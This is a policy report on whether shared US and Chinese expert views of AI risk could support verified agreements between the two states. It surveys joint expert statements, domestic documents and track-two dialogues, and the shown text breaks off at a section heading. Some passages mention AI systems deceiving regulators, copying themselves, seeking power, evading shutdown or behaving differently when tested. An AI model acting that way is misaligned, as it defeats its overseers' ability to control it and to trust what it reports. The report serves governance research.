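# Trust between US and Chinese AI experts, and whether shared views of risk can support verified agreements

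## The question and its terms

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable AI systems. Scientists and policy scholars in both countries warn that such systems could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, or act in ways their operators cannot stop. The two governments see AI as a contest between them, and each doubts what the other says about its intentions and precautions. The question is whether the experts' shared view of the dangers can support agreements between the two states, in particular agreements under which each state checks what the other does.

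The question gained some urgency in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that their first two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, along with several trade measures. The two leaders also agreed to open an official dialogue on AI, the first since talks in Geneva in May 2024. Even people who want this dialogue to succeed have fairly modest expectations of it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), writing from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University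 in Beijing, would begin with named contact points for AI emergencies. Verified agreements are much more demanding than either proposal.

### The balance in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The American ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their closest Chinese rivals come from the start-ups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai and the technology giant Alibaba, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the leading model has always been American since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its model data end in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months.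 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

Other measures of the gap give different results. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in late November the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on its index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. A percentage difference in test scores is not the same quantity as a lag in months, and on a test where every good model scores near the maximum, a long lag appears as a small difference.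 These measures also don't show how large a lead American officials would find comfortable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Anyone can download, run, test or alter these open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes this count to Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. However, closed models took 96 percent of the revenue on the marketplace between May and September 2025. Open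 weights both help and hinder arrangements between states, because a rival government can test an open-weight model on its own machines, but nobody can withdraw it once it is published.

China is weakest in chips. The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American companies have roughly 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware notes that several of the Chinese companies reject the charge.

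American export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad, are one reason for the shortage. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs the system, introduced controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Its stated aim was to restrict China's ability to buy such chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. By 2026 sellers needed licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre. A new rule restricts this by requiring a licence if sellers know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing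 performance", the official measure of computing capacity. That threshold, given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), works out at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect, which was also the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

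### Who can commit a state

The US and Chinese experts who discuss these dangers with each other differ a lot in what they know and what they can promise. Scientists inside companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek know most about what current models do, including models the public has not seen. Academics can speak more freely but usually have less computing power and less access. Think-tank scholars study policy and write for officials. Former officials know how a ministry reaches a decision and whom to call. None of them can make commitments on behalf of a state. The head of a laboratory can promise that a company will do something, which may be useful, but the promise doesn't bind the company's competitors or its government.

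Companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the authority to make policy and manage crises. Xiao calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap". Official dialogue, or track one, takes place between governments. Serving officials can commit a state, but only within their instructions. Track-two dialogue brings together scholars, scientists and former officials, who can say what they think because they don't sign agreements.

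### Trust, confidence and verification

Two families share a wooden house, and each heats its half with a stove. Soot in either chimney could catch fire, and the fire would spread to the other half. Both families believe this, so they have a shared assessment. They agree that each will have its chimney swept every autumn. In November one family says its chimney is clean, which is a safety claim. The other family trusts its neighbours if it believes they would pay for the sweep even if nobody could find out. It has confidence in them if it has heard them talk sensibly about soot and seen the brushes in their shed. It verifies the claim if it asks for the sweep's dated receipt or climbs up with a torch and looks.

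A government can fully understand the risks of AI and still skip safety measures to save money. It can also be hostile to another government and still have good evidence that the other is keeping an agreement.

A shared assessment is some degree of agreement between experts from both countries about a risk. They may agree that the risk exists, on how likely it is, on what evidence would show it, or on what to do about it. Agreement that a risk exists is the easiest to reach, but it is not enough to support a rule.

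Trust is a government's belief that the other side will keep to an arrangement even where a breach would go unseen. Sheehan considers trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" at this point, and proposes confidence instead. Confidence is a belief about the other side that rests on evidence one has seen. For Sheehan, it concerns the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, not its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously and test for it, the Americans cannot simply believe them, but a long conversation often reveals whether the officials have thought hard about it. That is useful evidence, though he grants that it does not guarantee action. Xiao also asks for "a minimum level of mutual confidence", but in a more political sense. She says it would help if governments avoided new sanctions just before a meeting and stopped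 treating every AI development as a move in a rivalry. Governments can have the first kind of confidence without the second. American officials could, for example, come away impressed by Chinese testing and still impose sanctions the following week.

A safety claim is a statement by a developer or a state that a given AI system lacks a dangerous capability or has adequate safeguards. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether another party keeps to an agreed rule or has made a true claim. Judging the evidence can be harder than gathering it, as a case from spring 2026 shows. In DeepSeek's published results, its V4 model was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, ran its own tests, some of them private, and found V4 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's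 tests and got the same result, so there is no sign that the company made up its numbers. The findings differed because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests, and CAISI had committed to its list beforehand.

DeepSeek's claim was about ability, but a claim about safety can mislead in the same way, by being true of the tests someone chose to report. CAISI is also part of a rival government, so officials in Beijing have as much reason to want its work checked as officials in Washington have to want DeepSeek's checked.

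### The argument in five premises

The hope that expert agreement can carry verified agreements between the two states rests on an argument that its supporters seldom spell out. It needs five premises:

1. Experts on both sides share an assessment of some of the risks.
2. That assessment reaches the people who decide.
3. Those people want an arrangement because of it.
4. Each state can check whether the other complies.
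5. Both states can accept the checking.

If all five premises are true, the experts' shared assessment can support a verified agreement. Any one can be false while the other four are true. If, for illustration, each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

The experts might agree only in general terms. Scientists in Boston and Beijing could both fear that a model will design a pathogen and still disagree about which test result would show that a model can do it. Negotiators would then have no agreed standard to write into a rule. Even if the experts agree on the specifics, Xiao's gap between expertise and authority means that a minister may hear about a risk late, or in a version that suits the agency passing it on.

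A leader who fully understands the experts may still conclude that the safest course is to build the dangerous system first. The words "because of it" in the third premise also matter, because governments could reach a deal for other reasons. Sheehan warns against a dialogue in which China offers more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, since he expects little from safety measures that a government adopts as a half-hearted concession. Such a deal could well come about, but it would depend on the price of chips, and the experts' agreement would not sustain it when that price changed.

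The last two premises are in tension. Whether compliance can be checked is partly an engineering question, and for some rules there may be nothing to observe from outside. Whether a state accepts the checking is a political question, and the more a check reveals, the less a state will like it. In the wooden house, the surest way to inspect the flue is to go through the neighbours' living room. In some areas of AI, Sheehan sees only a fine line between working out how to test for a new capability and working out how to build it. An inspector who learns enough to tell whether a model is dangerous might also learn how to make one. The same method therefore has to be both reliable and acceptable to the states being checked.

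The premises also have to be about the same thing. If the experts agree about engineered pathogens, the two presidents want an agreement about AI in nuclear command, and engineers know how to count chips in a data centre, each premise is true of a different thing, so no agreement would follow from them.

If the argument fails, other routes remain open. States sometimes make agreements for reasons that have nothing to do with scientists, and some useful arrangements need little checking. For example, a country that calls an emergency contact point knows at once if no one answers. Sheehan's own proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", requires no bargain. Each country would reduce the dangers of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share some of what they learned about testing. He concedes that this might not be enough. It would fall short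 where a precaution would set a country back so far in the race that it would take the precaution only if it knew its rival was doing the same. Those are the cases for which the two states would need verification.

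## What American and Chinese experts agree on

A shared assessment of a risk can stop at its existence or go much further. Suppose an American and a Chinese biologist both worry that an AI model will help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They could agree about any of these:

1. the hazard: a model could give an amateur this kind of help
2. its likelihood: how probable that is, and how soon it could happen
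3. the evidence: which test results would show that a particular model can do it
4. the response: what developers and governments should do about such a model
5. the breach: what someone would have to do, or fail to do, to break the rule

American and Chinese experts have publicly agreed on the hazards of AI many times. They also agree, mostly in general terms, on a fair amount of what developers and governments should do. They agree much less about evidence, and hardly at all about what would count as a breach of an agreement.

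### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The longest run of joint statements comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Four computer scientists started it in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. All four have signed each of the five statements so far.

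The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Nineteen people, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions, signed the statement in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They thought that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They also wanted red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that AI systems should never have, but didn't specify them. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately. Developers would have to satisfy their own regulators, but states would not check each other's compliance.

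In Beijing in March 2024, a larger group wrote the list. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps
- act to increase its own power and influence "unduly"
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention
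- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines

IDAIS lists the chief executive of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the head of research at ByteDance among the Beijing signatories, but no one from an American frontier company. The group also proposed an international audit of each country's regulations, but not its models, with access to global markets depending on the result.

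The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, went furthest on verification. Gardels prints the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their own authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. The scientists also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be getting close to a red line. Above a threshold, the developer would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low. The scientists hoped that states might one day be able to verify each other's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs, using new methods that keep companies' secrets private. This would be very close to the verified agreements this report considers, but it was a proposal for research. The scientists gave no values for the thresholds, and they wrote that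 the field still needed "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines".

By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories thought some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. IDAIS reports that they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two signatories from CAICT, a research institute that is linked to China's industry ministry and tests Chinese models.

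The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the result, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the English statement and its official Chinese translation. The scientists wrote mainly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Near the end, they mentioned loss of control, which had been the main subject in Shanghai.

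The scientists were also much more specific about the response. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release, and a delay if necessary, with a "legal compact" behind the rule. They wanted developers to check the identity of people who use the most capable cyber models, and to filter dangerous biology out of the training data of open-weight models. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders. But they asked each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models, and proposed no way for one state to check another.

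Two rival governments would probably accept a warning about terrorists more easily than one about their own laboratories. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the planned official talks as an attempt to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. His description is close to the London scientists' subject, but this doesn't show that they influenced him.

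The London statement also contains the first shared forecast that anyone can check soon. Earlier groups wrote of "the coming decades" or "our lifetimes". The London statement predicts that, within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain certain cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. By April 2027 it should be fairly clear whether the forecast was right, although the word "certain" is vague enough to leave room for dispute.

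The signatories seem to have put less work into the size of the danger. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese text. This is presumably a translation error, which someone would probably have caught if a rule had depended on the figures.

A more serious problem with the red lines is that, on a plain reading, some models of 2026 are close to two of them and may be over them. The Beijing list rules out systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems can now carry out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks, and that such systems give people substantial help with virology protocols, compared with the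 internet alone. But they didn't mention red lines or say whether any model had crossed one.

The two statements could both be true if a cyberattack started by a human doesn't count as autonomous, and if help with a laboratory protocol doesn't count as help with designing a weapon. The Beijing signatories had asked for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a real risk of anyone crossing them. Without such methods, each reader has to decide what "substantially" means, and no one is responsible for announcing a breach.

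### What each country writes for itself

A joint statement shows what people from both countries are willing to sign together. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, studied documents that governments and companies wrote for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. They excluded international declarations. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved their differences by talking them through.

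American and Chinese views overlapped strongly on two risks: that users don't know enough about the AI systems they deal with, and that the systems are unreliable. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, had moderate overlap. There was less agreement about policy. The only two policies with strong overlap were using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of people. Testing, outside audits and registration had moderate overlap, while risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability and controls on inputs such as computing power had weak overlap. A verified agreement would probably depend on several of the policies with moderate or weak overlap.

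The difference over testing matters most for safety claims. Both countries want developers to test models for dangerous chemistry, for example. But CAICT's benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. That kind of test checks whether a model will produce forbidden text. American evaluators were more interested in uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model could refuse every question on a list of banned chemicals and still help a patient user who asks about one innocent-looking step at a time. It would pass the content test but fail the uplift test, so the two governments could honestly report different results for the same model.

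American and Chinese approaches to auditors also differ. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American companies had promised to let outsiders test their models, partly because they wanted the testing to be independent. An Alibaba white paper described a neutral third party as an option for companies that couldn't do the evaluation themselves.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers give no formal measure of how consistently they tagged the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has rescinded. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, and he signed the Venice statement. The documents are also more than two years old, and Chinese experts' views have changed since. The Chinese scientists who signed the London statement accepted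 uplift studies as evidence about biological risk, so at least on this point, the experts seem closer together than the 2024 documents were.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, used a looser method. They searched for public statements in which officials and leading experts acknowledged extreme risks, and easily found them in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University, for instance, wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. The CEO of Anthropic told the US Senate that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes. The American examples also include testimony from Bengio, who works in Canada.

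Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledge the risks, so their collection shows that the worry exists in both countries but not how common it is in either. They say they didn't try to be systematic or look at how likely people thought the risks were, and they describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. Signature counts are a poor measure of how common the worry is. To find out, someone would have to ask comparable samples of American and Chinese researchers the same questions and report each country's answers separately.

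Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes more than 1,500 written submissions made in 2026 before an international meeting on AI governance. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop and use AI. People chose whether to write in, so this isn't a survey either. But the submissions suggest that an expert may sometimes share more priorities with a foreign expert than with her own government.

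### Reports with authors from both countries

Writing a long technical report together takes more agreement than signing a page of recommendations, at least if the authors have to settle the details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full control over the content.

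A report like this is useful because people in different countries can cite it without relying on a rival's account. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited the report in May 2026 to argue that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and that managing the risks had become a global problem. But nominating someone to a panel doesn't commit a government to anything, and experts can write a summary of the evidence together without drawing the same conclusions from it.

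The Singapore Consensus has the narrower aim of agreeing on what safety researchers should work on. Its 2025 edition reflected the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. They contributed as individuals. The list also includes people from the British, Korean and Japanese government AI safety institutes and from CAICT, but no one from CAISI, the American government centre that tested DeepSeek's model.

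Casper and Mindermann call the result a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document. The priorities include uplift studies for biological and chemical weapons, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A research priority is often a question that people agree they can't answer yet. The experts seem to agree that uplift is what matters and that they need a threshold, but they haven't agreed on the threshold and aren't sure they could trust a model's test results if they had one.

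### What "controllable" means

Some of the apparent agreement depends on words that have several meanings. Officials and scientists in both countries use "controllable", for example, or something like it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for AI that is controllable as well as safe, reliable and fair. The scientists at Ditchley feared that future systems would "escape human control altogether".

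But people who want AI to be controllable could mean at least three things: that the people who run a system can correct it and switch it off, that the state can decide which systems companies may offer and order them to withdraw one, or that the system's output stays within what the law allows people to read. A chatbot that never discusses a banned subject but copies itself onto other machines is controllable only in the third sense. A model that shuts down on command but will write about anything is controllable by its operator, but not in the third sense. Each operator of an open-weight model can correct or switch off only their own copy.

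When Chinese leaders talk about controlling AI, they sometimes mean that its operators should keep control of it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He listed misuse separately, so he probably wasn't just talking about what users do with AI. The chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) also separated misuse from loss of control, and asked countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

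A Chinese security standard for generative AI, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, is far more exact about content than about dangerous capabilities. The standard, from China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, tells companies to treat with caution any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also requires them to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. An inspector could check compliance with the content rule from a log file, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a company has been cautious.

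Suppose the two governments promise each other to keep their most capable models controllable. A year later, Chinese officials report that every registered model has passed its content tests, and American officials report that their companies can switch off any model they run. Both reports could be true, but neither government would have learned what it wanted to know. Negotiators would do better to drop the word "controllable" and ask, for example, whether the operator can stop every running copy of a model within an hour.

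The London statement has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the English version, "non-state actors" include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In the Chinese version, they are actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign networks under contract to a ministry is therefore a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. If the two states agreed to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, they could easily disagree about whether the agreement covered such a company. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who proposed emergency contact points, included a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks in her May 2026 list of realistic joint projects, as AI Safety in China notes.

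### A small group, and whether it means what it says

The organisers of these meetings choose whom to invite, and people who think the dangers are exaggerated have little reason to come. The participants also overlap. Yao, a founder of the International Dialogues, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, as do Bengio, Russell and Zhang. At least half of that committee's 14 members had already signed one of the Dialogues' statements. The Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus are therefore not independent evidence of what experts believe.

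A few dozen invited signatories can't show whether "Chinese scientists believe that AI could escape control". The group's size and selection matter less for writing a testing standard, which a small group can do if its members know the subject and officials listen to them.

A harsher objection is that Chinese talk of AI safety is insincere. On this view, it commits China to little, makes China look responsible, and gives Chinese companies time to catch up if it persuades Americans to slow down. The kind of evidence that MIRI collected can't rule this out. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, and it chose encouraging remarks, many of which Chinese officials made to foreign audiences at the UN, in Davos or at international conferences.

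Chinese institutions' actions at home are better evidence, particularly actions that require some sacrifice, but this evidence is mixed. Siddiqui and colleagues report that TC260 added AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons to its safety standard in 2024, then removed them from a later draft. But TC260's warning about models that deceive people or copy themselves appears in a technical standard for Chinese companies, so it probably wasn't written to impress Americans. CAICT does test models for hazardous chemical content, though its tests measure what models say more than how much they would help someone cause harm.

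China also has a national AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its leaders include Yao, as well as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who have also signed statements from the Dialogues. In June 2025 Yao warned in the Chinese debate that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in a study of the association for the Carnegie Endowment, expected it to shape conversations about frontier AI risks in China and abroad, but also thought it faced substantial challenges at home. Several of the country's best-known scientists seem unlikely to have joined a permanent organisation purely for show. But CnAISDA is not a regulator, so its existence is better evidence of what those scientists think than of what the government will make companies do.

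Chinese readers could raise the same doubt about the United States. Russell's signature is not evidence of the US administration's policy, and Vice President JD Vance has said that the future of AI will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Some Chinese experts also set conditions that Americans will dislike. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favours exchanging methods for evaluating models and reporting accidents. But according to AI Safety in China, she wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone. If many of her colleagues agree, Chinese experts could accept testing for dangerous capabilities in principle but reject the American version. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere decide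 together which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should produce before release, and how outsiders could check it without seeing a model's weights or a company's trade secrets.

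## What unofficial dialogue does and has done

An agreement between American and Chinese scientists on how to test a model for dangerous biology would not bind either government. It would affect policy only if it reached officials who could use it, and unofficial, or track-two, dialogue is one of the few ways it could. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to a September 2026 ChinaTalk article by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Some, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, issue public statements, but others work mostly in private, so it is harder to tell what they achieve.

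### How experts' talk could reach policy

At the most basic level, experts can help diplomats by finding out what the other side means by its words. In an afternoon, they could discover a difference like the London statement's two definitions of "non-state actors", before either government has signed anything.

Participants in unofficial talks can also try out ideas that officials can't. When a serving diplomat suggests a limit, the other side may treat it as an offer, and politicians at home may treat it as a concession. A professor can suggest the same limit without committing anyone. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, says governments have "total deniability" about the results of unofficial talks. Deniability also helps with subjects governments prefer to keep quiet about. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* includes the disclosure of AI models'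 unintended capabilities, since governments may have security reasons to say little about what their country's systems can do.

Participants then have to get the results to officials, by briefing them or sending a report. Edelman thinks officials rely on this help because they don't have time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study on every subject. A participant may also take a government job and bring the ideas along. Former officials join dialogues too. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy under Joe Biden before he led the American team in one of them. Someone with his background can tell the others which ideas a ministry could use.

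### When governments listen

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, calls a group of experts who influence states an epistemic community. He defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share:

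- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would help
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid
- a common policy project, to which they apply their professional skills

Haas argues that uncertainty gives experts influence, because officials need them most when success depends heavily on what other states do and when nobody can fully estimate a policy's consequences. His examples include strategies to avoid nuclear war and the suspected damage to the ozone layer. Experts interpret the problem for officials, who may then see their country's interests differently. If these experts also gain power inside ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of how these bodies work, and cooperation can continue after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

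AI easily meets the condition of uncertainty. But Haas limits the information experts provide to accounts of how social or physical processes work, and explicitly excludes guesses about other states' intentions. An AI scientist can tell a minister how a model might evade a shutdown command, but has no special knowledge of whether the other government would keep a promise to prevent such evasion, which is often what the minister most wants to know.

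American and Chinese AI experts only partly fit the definition of an epistemic community. They share many beliefs about the hazards, and some of them have a common policy project. They are weakest on shared standards of validity, because they haven't agreed on which test results would show that a model is dangerous. This might matter a lot, since Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, expects more cohesive communities to have more influence. But Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control played a key role in spreading it abroad, although they were several factions united mainly against their rivals.

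Timing probably helps the AI experts influence policy. Cross cites a study of European acid rain policy that found experts were more likely to have influence early in policymaking. Kimmel thinks both governments are still early in developing their positions on AI safety.

Political attention probably weakens AI experts' influence on policy. A study in Haas's collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts' agreement could shape policy only in areas away from the main political fights. AI is not such an area in 2026. Edelman finds it remarkable that a technology is among the top issues when the American and Chinese presidents meet. That attention helps experts get a hearing but also gives politicians more reasons to overrule them.

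### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), where participants from both teams describe the talks, CISS deputy director Xiao recalls that Brookings proposed them to a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a forum in July 2019. The teams had met 11 times by January 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had met 14 times by June 2026.

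The meetings took place in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and for the first few years the teams published nothing about them. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue when he worked at Brookings, thinks privacy, dinners and side conversations helped the participants trust each other. But that trust is between people who have met many times, and neither government can use it to judge whether the other would keep a promise that nobody can check.

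Before the early meetings, each team wrote memos about how AI systems can fail. Meserole considers these among the most useful things the teams did. If American officials believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand how military AI systems can go wrong, they may expect China to deploy such systems without safeguards and conclude that the United States has to cut corners to keep up. A competent Chinese memo weakens that argument by giving the Americans confidence, in Sheehan's sense, about what Chinese experts understand, though it can't show that the Chinese military acts on that understanding.

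The teams also played out imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, and deliberately made it impossible to tell which country was at fault. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides sometimes took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each side worried about most.

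Their most visible product is a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to write shared ones. CISS counts three terminology reports so far.

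These reports can show diplomats where the two countries' definitions differ, but diplomats would still have to negotiate definitions that both countries accept, because an inspector can't apply a rule whose terms are defined in two ways. That could take a long time. Xiao says she was encouraged that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, but the glossary took ten years of difficult discussions, and few people expect AI development to pause that long.

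The participants also can't answer every question, either because they don't know or because they can't say. At a public event in January 2025, a journalist asked how the two countries' militaries differ in their use of AI, and at first none of the panelists answered. Schneider then said that none of them could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, and that the American team was still waiting for similar public statements from the Chinese side.

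More recently the teams have worked on the risks from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan suggests that the two countries should agree on safety guidelines for models, so that attackers can't just use models from the country with weaker safeguards. He also wants them to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to set up emergency channels in case someone attacks one country and makes it look like the work of the other.

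Other members of both teams reply in the same collection. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings finds the proposals sensible, but warns that computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes weapons easier to control. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese team, prefers small steps that target specific kinds of misuse without holding back ordinary AI development. His colleague Zheng Lefeng doubts that cooperation between two countries is enough, because attackers can turn to the least regulated systems anywhere.

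The governments later adopted similar ideas. The talks Bessent described in May were to produce a "protocol" on best practices, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But these ideas are fairly obvious, and many people outside the dialogue had proposed them. Events may also have mattered more than essays. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, by the American policy writers MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), traces the new American interest in AI risks mainly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose limited release had raised security concerns that spring.

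### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The dialogue's participants often mention a larger success, the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Did the experts prepare this agreement?

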